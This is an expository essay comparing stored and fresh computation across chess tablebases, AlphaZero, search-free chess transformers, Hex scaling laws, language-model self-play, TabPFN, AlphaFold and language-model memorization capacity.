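The complete set now covers positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man took five months to generate it on two machines, one running 384 threads. It contains 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. In one position, White can force a win but needs 1,034 half-moves (turns by either player) to reach the winning capture.

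With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions, roughly 90 times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1*, a partial table from 2025, covers 1.3% of them in 63 tebibytes. It includes only positions where a white and a black pawn block each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until someone makes a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece ending with a known value, so these positions can be solved without the rest of the eight-piece set. About half of the eight-piece endings in real games are of this kind. One arose in a 1984 world championship game between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish convincingly that only one bishop move would draw, and a single lookup in the table now gives the same answer.

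In May 2026 de Man published a generator that can in principle produce the full eight-piece set on ordinary hardware. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, he estimated that the finished set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes. One of the easier tables took 5 hours and 40 minutes to generate, and he estimated 12.5 days for the largest tables without pawns. He considers the computation "quite doable" but doesn't know who would store the files.

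A tablebase has no amortization gap, since every stored answer is exact, but its size limits it. At 0.35 bits per position, a table for all of chess would take about 2 × 10⁴³ bytes, roughly 10³⁰ times the size of the seven-piece set. A program for the full game has to store something much smaller than a list of answers, and it loses exactness as a result.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero stores its conclusions in a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains how it learns. The network takes a position $s$ and returns $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where the policy $\mathbf{p}$ gives each possible move a probability and the value $v$ estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 to 1. The weights $\theta$ start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

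A tree search then improves on the policy. It runs 800 simulations from the current position, each following one line of play. At every step, the search favours moves with a high probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the average values of the moves that led there. Good moves gradually receive more visits. At the end, each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, and these probabilities form a vector $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.

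In self-play, the program chooses moves for both sides according to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ until the game ends. The rules then supply the result $z$, which is 1, 0 or −1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term compares the predicted result with the actual one, the second compares the policy with the search outcome, and the third penalizes large weights. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.3 and estimates the position's value at 0.2. If 480 of the 800 simulations then go through that move and the player wins, training pushes the probability towards 0.6 and the estimate towards 1.

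AlphaZero distills its own search into its network. The next search starts from a better network, so the same 800 simulations find better moves, and the network then learns from those moves.

The search also compensates for errors in the network. Traditional engines look for the best line against the best replies, so one badly overrated position can determine the choice of move. AlphaZero averages over all the positions it has examined after a move, and Silver and colleagues suggest that errors then tend to cancel out.

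AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself at about 40 milliseconds per move. DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips, called TPUs, to play the games, and a few dozen newer ones to train the network. The game-playing chips alone used 45,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running a single chip for just over five years. After four hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, then the champion chess program.

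The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), reports that the trained AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish. It still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of the thinking time. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 60 million. This comparison exaggerates the saving in computation, because one pass through AlphaZero's network takes far more arithmetic than one of Stockfish's evaluations.

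AlphaZero also rediscovered a good deal of human chess knowledge without seeing a human game. During training it found and frequently played each of the twelve most common human openings. Players worked out these openings over centuries, but enough computation can recover them from the rules.

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero some things besides the rules. They list a network layout that matches the board's grid, a cap on game length, and the typical number of legal moves, which they used to set how much the program experiments. They also supplied a learning method that DeepMind had developed on the game of Go. None of this specifies which positions are good. An overseer with the rules and the published method has all the information about chess that went into AlphaZero's judgments, but lacks the computation behind them.

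### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, began by learning from databases of human games, because nobody had managed to write down successful rules of thumb for judging Go positions (*Learning to Play*, 2026). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone.

Records of human games show which moves people choose, information that the rules don't contain. This information can speed up learning to play well, but it turned out not to be necessary. In the 2018 experiments, DeepMind trained AlphaZero on Go from the rules alone, and after 30 hours of training it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

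AlphaGo Zero used another shortcut, which does follow from the rules. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of the position, so every position yields eight training examples. AlphaZero did not use this fact, because chess lacks the same symmetry, yet it won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. More computation made up for leaving the symmetry out.

### Distilling a chess engine into a network

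AlphaZero still searches when it plays. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play without search, using only stored conclusions. They took 10 million Lichess games, containing about 530 million different positions, and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a given move. A single copy of the engine would need 8,864 days, or about 24 years, to do this labelling. The dataset, ChessBench, is public.

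Transformers then learned to predict Stockfish's estimate from a position and a move. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the highest-scoring one, without examining the opponent's replies. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess.

Memorization can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occurred in the training data. Performance also improved with larger networks and datasets, and networks with too few layers did much worse. Ruoss and colleagues had expected depth to help, since a transformer might carry out successive steps of a calculation in successive layers, but the benefit levelled off at around 16 layers.

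The network earned its 2895 rating against humans on Lichess, but reached only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations: humans resign lost games that programs play on, the two groups of players rarely meet and so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had some help from Stockfish, because in overwhelmingly winning positions it sometimes wandered between different winning plans. When the network's five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them.

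This network learned from more than the rules of chess. Its training positions came from human games, and the labels came from an engine whose evaluation network had learned from an earlier version of the engine that used human rules of thumb. All of these sources are public, but there are more of them than AlphaZero used.

### Stored and fresh computation compared

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between their networks and other programs, some with search switched off. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about 10 points in 11 games.

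| Program | Computation when choosing a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | One pass through the network | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | One pass per legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | One pass through the network | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | One pass per legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
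| Leela with search | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | One pass per legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. With search, AlphaZero should score about 98% against its policy alone. These differences show how much new computation during play can add to a strong network. They don't measure what search could do by itself, since every simulation relies on the network.

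Longer training and better design have given Leela's network much of the strength that AlphaZero needs search to reach. Leela's policy is 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, which is about three quarters of what AlphaZero gains from 400 simulations.

Stockfish gets about the same total time per position in both rows, because a typical position has roughly 30 legal moves and 30 × 50 milliseconds is 1.5 seconds. The engine gains 224 points when it can divide the time itself, presumably because it spends less of it on hopeless moves. The dataset needed a value for every move, so the labels came from the weaker setup, which gives each move a fixed 50 milliseconds.

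These figures allow a rough break-even calculation. The labelling took about 766 million seconds of engine time. At 1.5 seconds per position, the same time would pay for a fresh analysis of

$$\frac{766{,}000{,}000}{1.5} \approx 510{,}000{,}000$$

positions. If a player makes 40 moves per game, this is nearly 13 million games. The figure is close to the number of positions in the dataset, as it should be, because labelling a position takes about as long as analysing it. Storing the engine's conclusions saves engine time only if users ask about more positions than the engine labelled.

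The calculation leaves out the computation needed to train and run the network. Training took a few times 10²¹ FLOP, judging by the network's size and the 41 billion examples it processed. Running it takes about 427 billion operations per move, or around 4 milliseconds on a chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second. More importantly, the network is 636 points weaker than Stockfish with 1.5 seconds. If users had to send one position in five back to the engine, the break-even point would rise to about 640 million.

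Better design can considerably reduce the computation needed to produce a stored answer. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) changed how a transformer represents the relations between squares, so that it can link a bishop's square to a distant one on the same diagonal as easily as to a neighbouring one. Their largest network reached a rating of 2347 with a single pass per position, slightly above Ruoss and colleagues' 2299 in the same kind of test, with about a thirtieth of the arithmetic. Scoring every legal move raised the rating to 2385. In these 2024 results, the best networks playing without search were still well below the engines that search. The training data also came from search, as it consisted of 500 million games that an earlier program had played against itself, examining 600 positions per move.

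However, fresh computation does not always beat a trained network. In one game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela had set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break through. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as easily winning. Monroe and Chalmers' network gave a 76% chance of a draw in a single pass and found the only drawing move. The game ended in a draw. To detect a fortress, a search must look further ahead than any winning attempt could last, whereas a network can recognise the pattern.

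### The exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a given amount of training replaces in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and rated them in some 700 million games. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones varied the size of the search from 1 position to 512. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed about a fifteenth as much compute per move to play equally well, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

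Let $C$ be the training compute and $t$ the compute per move. Because $\log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$, programs of equal strength satisfy $t \propto C^{-1.18}$. A program that plays $n$ moves in its lifetime uses $C + nt$ in total, and setting the derivative with respect to $C$ to zero gives the cheapest combination:

$$C = 1.18\,nt.$$

At Jones's exchange rate, the program that reaches a given strength with the least total compute therefore uses slightly more compute for training than for all the moves it will ever play. Suppose a program's training took a million times the compute of one move. Training ten times longer would take an extra nine million moves' worth of compute and save 14/15 of the compute for each move at the same strength, so it would reduce total compute after about 9.6 million moves.

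Jones had expected compute at playing time to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests the key difference is that a search optimises for a single position, while training has to optimise for all of them.

In these experiments, training a network to perfect play on the 9 × 9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card, and each added row and column multiplied the compute by about seven. If that continued, a 13 × 13 board would take the same card around 300 days.

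It is unclear how far the exchange rate applies beyond Hex. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength also rises predictably with compute in Connect Four and Pentago. If the same law holds for chess and Go, AlphaZero's networks were up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. A larger network would have played better after the same training time, but it would also have taken longer for each evaluation, which matters in timed games.

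For language models, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a hypothesis by Villalobos and Atkinson that doubling training compute makes up for halving inference compute. Under this general assumption, ten times the training compute would make up for a tenfold cut in inference compute, compared with the fifteenfold cut Jones measured in one game.

### Self-play with language models

Chess suits self-play because the rules produce an endless supply of positions and score every finished game. For most other subjects, somebody has to supply the problems and a way to score the answers. In the language-model systems that *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* reviews, a single model often invents the problems and solves them, and sometimes it also judges the answers.

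In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, the model writes its own programming exercises. Some give a program and its input and ask for the output, some give a program and its output and ask for an input that produces it, and some give examples of inputs and outputs and ask for the program. The system runs the code to check each answer. In the review's measurements, the last type contained much more learnable structure (epiplexity) than the other two, which fits the idea that working backwards teaches a model more.

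Absolute Zero uses no outside collection of exercises, but it still relies on an outside checker and a pretrained model. The checker is a program that executes code correctly regardless of what the model has learned. The pretrained model's weights already hold what it learned from a large body of human text. AlphaZero began with random weights, but a language model that did the same could not write a meaningful exercise.

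R-Zero, another 2025 system, has no checker. The model answers each problem several times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct and favours problems that the model can only just solve. But a vote can't correct a mistake that most attempts share, and training on the result may reinforce it. R-Zero's performance peaked early and then declined.

Even with a reliable checker, a system that chooses its own problems can choose trivial ones. Absolute Zero tended to drift towards exercises such as a program that returns its input unchanged. AlphaZero cannot make chess easier in this way, because the rules fix what counts as winning and it plays against itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does.

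Most of the proposed remedies add information from outside. Some systems periodically give the model correct answers to keep its judgments accurate, and one, SPICE, has the model write problems about documents from an external collection. *Self-Play Only Evolves* goes further and recommends having the model look for new material that suits its current ability. Such a system would learn from text as well as from its own computation, and its source material would grow with every document it used.

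### TabPFN and synthetic tables

TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, applies a related idea to statistics, using artificial data instead of self-play. Its designers wrote a program that invents random cause-and-effect relations, uses them to generate tables, and hides some of the entries. The original network learned to fill in the hidden entries by training on millions of these tables and no real data. A user can then give it a real table, such as the test results of patients with known diagnoses, and ask it to predict a new patient's diagnosis. The network answers without further training.

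Let $D$ be the user's table, $x$ the new patient's test results, $y$ the diagnosis, and $\phi$ one of the processes that the generating program could have invented. The ideal prediction averages over all of these processes, giving more weight to those that fit the table:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi.$$

TabPFN approximates this average by amortized inference, like the method of Stuhlmüller and colleagues but for a whole family of problems at once.

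The facts about patients come from the user's table. The designers supply a prior, their assumption about which kinds of process are likely to produce real tables. The official rules of chess determine the right answer, but nothing comparable exists for tables in general. If a real table arose in a way that the generating program rarely or never imitates, the network's answer may be poor, however long it trained. Another team could use the same amount of computation with different assumptions that seem just as reasonable, and its network would give different answers.

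## AlphaFold: conclusions drawn from measured structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Physics largely determines that shape, so its role is roughly that of the rules in chess.

The biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein adopts the shape with the lowest free energy. According to *Deep Learning for Protein Complex Prediction and Design* (2026), physics-based prediction rests on this hypothesis. If $s$ is the sequence, $x$ the positions of the atoms and $G$ the free energy, then the shape is

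$$x^\star(s) = \arg\min_x G(x; s).$$

This is an instance of Amos's general problem, where the sequence is the question and the energy measures how bad an answer is. Solving it from scratch takes an accurate formula for $G$ and an efficient way to search for the minimum. The formulas that computers can handle, called force fields, are approximations. The search is also enormous, since a chain of 100 residues would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes even if each residue could take only three positions.

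*How Do Proteins Fold?* (2025) describes the usual explanation for how real proteins fold without trying every possible shape, which is that the energy slopes towards the folded shape like a rugged funnel. A computer can simulate the descent by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms slightly, and repeating. Each step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so a simulated millisecond takes some 500 billion steps. The company D. E. Shaw Research built a series of supercomputers, named Anton, solely to run such simulations. The first simulated roughly 16 microseconds a day for a small protein in water, so a millisecond would take about two months. Many proteins need much longer than a millisecond to fold.

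### Two archives

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind entered in a 2020 prediction contest, avoids the simulation by using two kinds of record. The first is the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of structures that laboratories have measured since 1971. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report that the archive covers around 100,000 unique proteins and that a single structure takes months to years of work to determine. They trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released by the end of April 2018.

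RCSB PDB's *Impact* page, from the archive's American office, cites a 2017 analysis that estimated the cost of replicating the archive at $12 billion. The office's own later estimate assumes an average of $100,000 per structure. These figures are rough. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB*, written when the archive held nearly 90,000 structures, estimates that measuring them all again would cost $1–10 billion, and puts the cost in high-throughput projects at about $70,000 per structure. By July 2026 the archive held more than 250,000 structures, according to *RCSB protein data Bank*. At $100,000 each, 250,000 structures would cost $25 billion to replicate.

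The second kind of record is the sequence database. Sequencing a protein is far cheaper than measuring its shape, so there are far more sequences than structures. Jumper and colleagues searched four collections. The largest, which they assembled and released themselves, covers 2.2 billion protein sequences in 66 million families. Accuracy in the contest fell by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale without this collection, and by 0.7 without MGnify, a database of sequences from environmental samples. It fell by 6.1 without either, so each could largely replace the other.

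These sequences contain indirect evidence about shape. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier may spoil the fit unless the other becomes smaller, so the two positions tend to change together over millions of years. Biologists look for such pairs in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one related protein per row and matching positions in the same column. Two columns that vary together suggest that the two residues are in contact.

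### From an alignment to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching the databases for relatives of the given sequence and building an alignment. It can also take in up to four measured structures of related proteins, called templates. The network then keeps one table that describes each residue in each related sequence and another that describes every pair of residues in the target protein.

A stack of 48 blocks, which Jumper and colleagues named the Evoformer, updates both tables in turn. Each block passes information from the alignment to the pair table by multiplying the descriptions of two columns row by row and adding up the results, which picks up positions that vary together. It also passes information back, so a tentative estimate of which residues are close affects how the next block processes the alignment.

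The pair table has to describe a structure that can exist in space. If residues A and B are 5 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) apart and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that contains it. This design doesn't force the distances to be consistent, but it makes consistency easy to learn.

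The final part, the structure module, produces coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and shifts and turns them until they form a chain. The whole network then runs again, normally three times, with its own output as an extra input.

During training, the program compares its prediction with the measured structure from the viewpoint of each residue. Let $T_k$ be the operation that moves the predicted structure so that residue $k$ sits in a standard position, and $T'_k$ the same for the measured structure. With predicted atoms $x_i$ and measured atoms $x'_i$, the main error is the average over all $k$ and $i$ of

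$$\min\big(c,\ \lVert T_k(x_i) - T'_k(x'_i)\rVert\big),$$

where the cap $c$ keeps a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating. The formula contains no energy. A force field comes in only at the end, when a short clean-up removes overlapping atoms and distorted bonds, and Jumper and colleagues found that it doesn't improve accuracy.

Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, studied how the geometry develops in OpenFold, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. After each block, they used a simple linear formula to estimate the final distances between residues from the pair table. The formula accounted for 50% of the variation at the start, 83% around the 18th block, hardly more by the 33rd, and 93% at the end. In the middle blocks, where this figure barely rose, disabling a component that processes the alignment badly damaged the final structure. The researchers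 suggest that the network alternates between using evolutionary information and refining the geometry, though they don't claim to have shown that this alternation causes the improvement.

DeepMind trained one network on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days. At the chips' top speed, this would be 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The true figure is probably about half that, which is close to the figure for the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues. An earlier network had predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences with no measured structure, and the final network trained on three parts predictions to one part measured structures. Although the predictions contained no new measurements, training on them considerably improved accuracy.

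In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. On 3,144 later structures without a close relative in the training data, its median error was 1.46 ångströms.

### Three prices for one structure

Simulation and prediction can both run on ordinary graphics cards, so they can be roughly compared. A current card simulates one or two microseconds of a small protein's motion in water per day. The dollar figures for computing assume that a card rents for $2 an hour.

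| Method | Time for one structure | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory measurement | Months to years | $100,000 |
| Simulation of one millisecond | Two months on the first Anton, or 1.4 to 2.7 years on one card | $24,000–48,000 on one card |
| AlphaFold 2, for 384 residues | 1.1 minutes on one card, plus the database search | 4 cents, plus the search |

The simulation looks cheaper than the measurement only because it covers a millisecond, which is enough for a small protein that folds quickly. A protein that takes a second to fold would need a thousand times as much computing, which would cost at least $24 million and keep a single card busy for more than a thousand years. Errors in the force field could still lead to the wrong shape. However, a successful simulation shows how the protein folds, which AlphaFold 2 doesn't.

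The break-even formula gives very different answers depending on what counts as up-front work. Training one network took about 34,000 core-hours, and simulating a millisecond takes 12,000 to 24,000 card-hours. If we crudely treat a core-hour and a card-hour as equal, training breaks even after two or three proteins. If the up-front work also includes the $12 billion archive, and the alternative is to measure each new protein for $100,000, the break-even point is 120,000 proteins. The archive held roughly that many structures in 2017, the year of the $12 billion estimate, as one would expect if that estimate also assumed about $100,000 per structure. Researchers have since used AlphaFold 2 to predict hundreds of millions of structures, which is past both break-even points, at least where a prediction is good enough to replace a measurement.

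### How few structures are enough

Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, tested how much of the archive the network needs. They trained OpenFold on about 132,000 distinct protein chains and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Then they trained it again on random samples of those chains, without the extra predicted structures. They scored how closely the predicted distances between nearby residues matched the measured ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

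A short training run on the full set of chains reached 0.83, compared with about 0.90 for a full-length run. With 10,000 chains, 7.6% of the total, the short run passed 0.81. With only 1,000 chains it reached 0.64, slightly above the 0.62 the first AlphaFold scored in the 2018 contest after training on over 100,000 chains. The gain over the first AlphaFold comes from a better network design, since the new network trained on about a hundredth of the data.

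Reducing the variety of training proteins did more harm than reducing their number. Ahdritz and colleagues grouped proteins by topology, meaning the way the chain runs through the structure, and removed whole groups from the training set. A network trained on a tenth of the topologies, about 6,400 chains, did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. A network trained on only a twentieth of the topologies still scored 0.57 on a general test set.

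The most severe test separated training proteins by their two most common building blocks, spiral helices and flat sheets. A network trained on mainly helical proteins scored 0.69 on the general test set, and one trained on mainly sheet proteins scored 0.71. When the helix-trained network was given a protein made almost entirely of sheets, it didn't form the sheets properly and added a small helix where none belonged, but it didn't fail catastrophically. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mostly from local patterns and less from whole folds.

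Besides training on measured structures, every one of these networks received alignments, which hold a good deal of structural information by themselves. Earlier programs had worked out contacts from alignments without using any measured structures. The networks in the short runs also failed to learn rare structural elements, and they lacked the approximate energy function that, on one reading, the fully trained network has. These results therefore do not mean that a thousand measurements contain nearly everything there is to know about protein shapes.

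### Learned physics or learned regularities

AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million weights, or 700 for each distinct chain in OpenFold's training set. That is enough to store a rough outline of many known structures, so the network's size doesn't rule out memorization.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) propose in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that AlphaFold has learned an energy function of its own. In their account, the network uses the alignment to find the right region to search, then moves downhill to the nearest minimum. They use "energy" to mean any function that is lowest near the true structure and generally tracks how likely a shape is, not the free energy that a physicist would measure.

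If so, the network should be able to rate a structure's accuracy without an alignment, even if it couldn't have found that structure. Roney and Ovchinnikov took 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate structures of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold 2 the target's sequence and one candidate as a template, with the candidate's sequence and most of its side-chain atoms removed. They scored each candidate from the network's confidence and how closely its output matched the candidate.

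The score's average rank correlation with the candidates' true quality was 0.925, compared with 0.831 for the best specialised network and 0.760 for Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function. Without alignments or templates, AlphaFold 2's own predictions for these proteins were poor, with an average TM-score of 0.408. The TM-score measures overall similarity from 0 to 1, and two structures that score above 0.5 generally share a fold. The network could therefore identify good structures that it couldn't produce itself. Some of these proteins may have been in its training data, but it also beat every rival method at ranking candidates from the 2020 contest, whose proteins were not in its training data.

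A chess network can store a good evaluation of positions and still gain a great deal from search. Similarly, Roney and Ovchinnikov tried adding search to AlphaFold, using a second copy to generate candidate structures and improving them step by step according to the first copy's score. This clearly improved the prediction for 50 of 123 proteins, but the search sometimes got stuck on bad structures.

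In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) found further signs of physics in AlphaFold 2 by slightly blurring and weakening its weights. As the damage spread through more blocks of the network, the predicted structure of ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein, lost its internal contacts in the same order as in laboratory experiments. Random changes of the same size produced only broken chains. Ubiquitin was the only one of three proteins for which the method agreed with experiment. With KaiB, which switches between two folds, the method never recovered the fold that AlphaFold 2 normally misses. For α-synuclein, which has no fixed shape, five separately trained networks gave five different results.

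On the other reading, AlphaFold mainly recognises which known kind of fold a sequence belongs to and then adjusts the details. Most of the evidence for this comes from altering the input sequences. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced more and more of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing the replacements to be as disruptive as possible. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor, still predicted the original fold on average for single-chain proteins with 40% of their residues replaced. It also usually predicted the original fold for such proteins when a tenth of their residues were deleted. The results were the same for proteins with no close relative in the training data.

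Feldman and colleagues did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory, and a few may fold as predicted. Most of them probably wouldn't fold at all, but AlphaFold 3 always returns coordinates, so only a low confidence score can indicate this. With a fifth of the residues replaced, its average confidence was still 0.62, just above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a reliable prediction.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested programs on a problem with simpler physics, predicting how a protein holds a small molecule. One test used an enzyme that binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier, partly because positively charged residues attract ATP's negative charge. Masters and colleagues removed this attraction by replacing every residue in the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid. AlphaFold 3 and three similar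 programs all still placed the ATP in the site. When the researchers filled the site with large residues instead, two of the programs still put the ATP entirely inside, and some predictions had overlapping atoms.

Masters and colleagues then altered the binding sites of 285 complexes in three ways and ran AlphaFold 3 on each altered version. With each alteration, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. AlphaFold 3 and another program, Chai-1, did respond to some changes in the small molecule itself. When they added groups of atoms that should push a sugar out of its pocket, AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar away gradually as the additions accumulated, while Chai-1 moved it at the first addition.

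Proteins that switch between folds provide similar evidence. In *AlphaFold2 has more to learn about protein energy landscapes*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2023) generated over 280,000 predictions for 93 such proteins and found both folds for only about a quarter of them, although both were probably in the training data. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes how another team retrained the network without the alternative shapes. The network predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate, but consistently failed on fold-switching proteins whose second fold it had never seen.

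The two readings are compatible, as Khire and colleagues point out. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* found that AlphaFold's scores correlate with the measured strength of binding to the protein LC8. It concludes that the network has learned an energy function, but one that probably resembles nature's only near the minima. This would explain most of the results. Candidate structures for a natural protein lie near a minimum, where the network ranks them well. A protein with 40% of its residues ruined may have no minimum near the old fold, and the archive doesn't show what happens to such a chain because laboratories mostly measure proteins that fold.

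Some researchers now add physics to the training. According to *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026), a network trained only to reproduce structures can succeed by memorizing features that don't generalize. One model that was also trained to predict energies did well at reconstructing whole folds and at unrelated tasks, such as predicting laboratory magnetic-resonance signals. Its designers found that the energy task was essential to these results.

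### Computation for one overseer, information for another

Whether AlphaFold supplies computation or information depends on what one starts with. To the extent that the laws of physics and a protein's sequence determine its shape, a reasoner with both and unlimited computing power would learn nothing from AlphaFold's prediction. The model would save only the work of simulation. However, AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements of real folded proteins, not by simulating the physics.

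An overseer who has both archives and the training procedure also lacks only computation, and much less of it, since producing the weights takes 11 days on 128 cores. But an overseer with neither the Protein Data Bank nor the means to simulate folding also lacks information, which more processors for training can't supply. In that case, the weights provide the results of decades of experiments. The OpenFold tests suggest that a small part of the archive could replace most of the missing information. At $100,000 each, measuring 10,000 chains would cost about $1 billion instead of $12 billion.

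Physics and a protein's sequence do not always determine its structure. Some proteins fold only around another molecule, such as the iron-containing haem group, or together with other protein chains. AlphaFold 2 often predicts these structures correctly even when the partner is not included in its input. Jumper and colleagues explain that it learns to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Its predictions therefore also reflect the conditions under which biologists chose to measure similar proteins, which nobody could derive from the sequence alone.

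AlphaFold 2 takes some of its information from related sequences, which it looks up for every prediction, rather than from its weights. Its accuracy drops substantially when it finds fewer than about 30. ESMFold, a program from 2022, moves this step into training. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, it builds on a language model trained on a huge collection of protein sequences and needs no alignment of related sequences when it makes a prediction. It is less accurate than AlphaFold 3, but in Feldman and colleagues' tests its predictions changed much sooner as the mutations accumulated. They suggest that one possible reason is that AlphaFold's alignment still describes the protein's intact relatives, which partly masks the damage.

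## Language models: conclusions drawn from published text

A language model learns by predicting the next token throughout a huge collection of text. Anyone with an internet connection and a good library can read most of that text, although developers add private text and paid labels. The collection covers almost every subject, but it contains mistakes and contradictions, so it settles far fewer questions than the rules of chess do.

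A model can get three kinds of knowledge from this material. The first is a fact that a document states, such as the boiling point of a solvent. The second is a conclusion that follows from several documents but that none of them states. For example, one article reports that a food thins the blood and another reports that thinner blood relieves a disease, so the food might relieve the disease. The third is a pattern that appears only across a very large number of documents, such as how a certain type of brain experiment usually turns out.

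An overseer with a search engine can check the boiling point in a minute, but nobody can read enough to find every regularity that a model might. Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so this is some 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute, without ever stopping, would need

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{250 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 86{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

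Training collections have grown since then. Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) on 36 trillion tokens, or about 205,000 years at the same rate. Some of this is computer code, and some is text that earlier models wrote.

### How much text fits in the weights

A model's weights are much smaller than its training text, so it can't keep most of the text word for word. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training networks on random strings. These strings contain no patterns, so a network can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the researchers added strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000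 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could therefore hold at most about 250 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. At four characters per token, its training text fills about 60 terabytes. Even if compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, the weights could hold only about half a percent of it.

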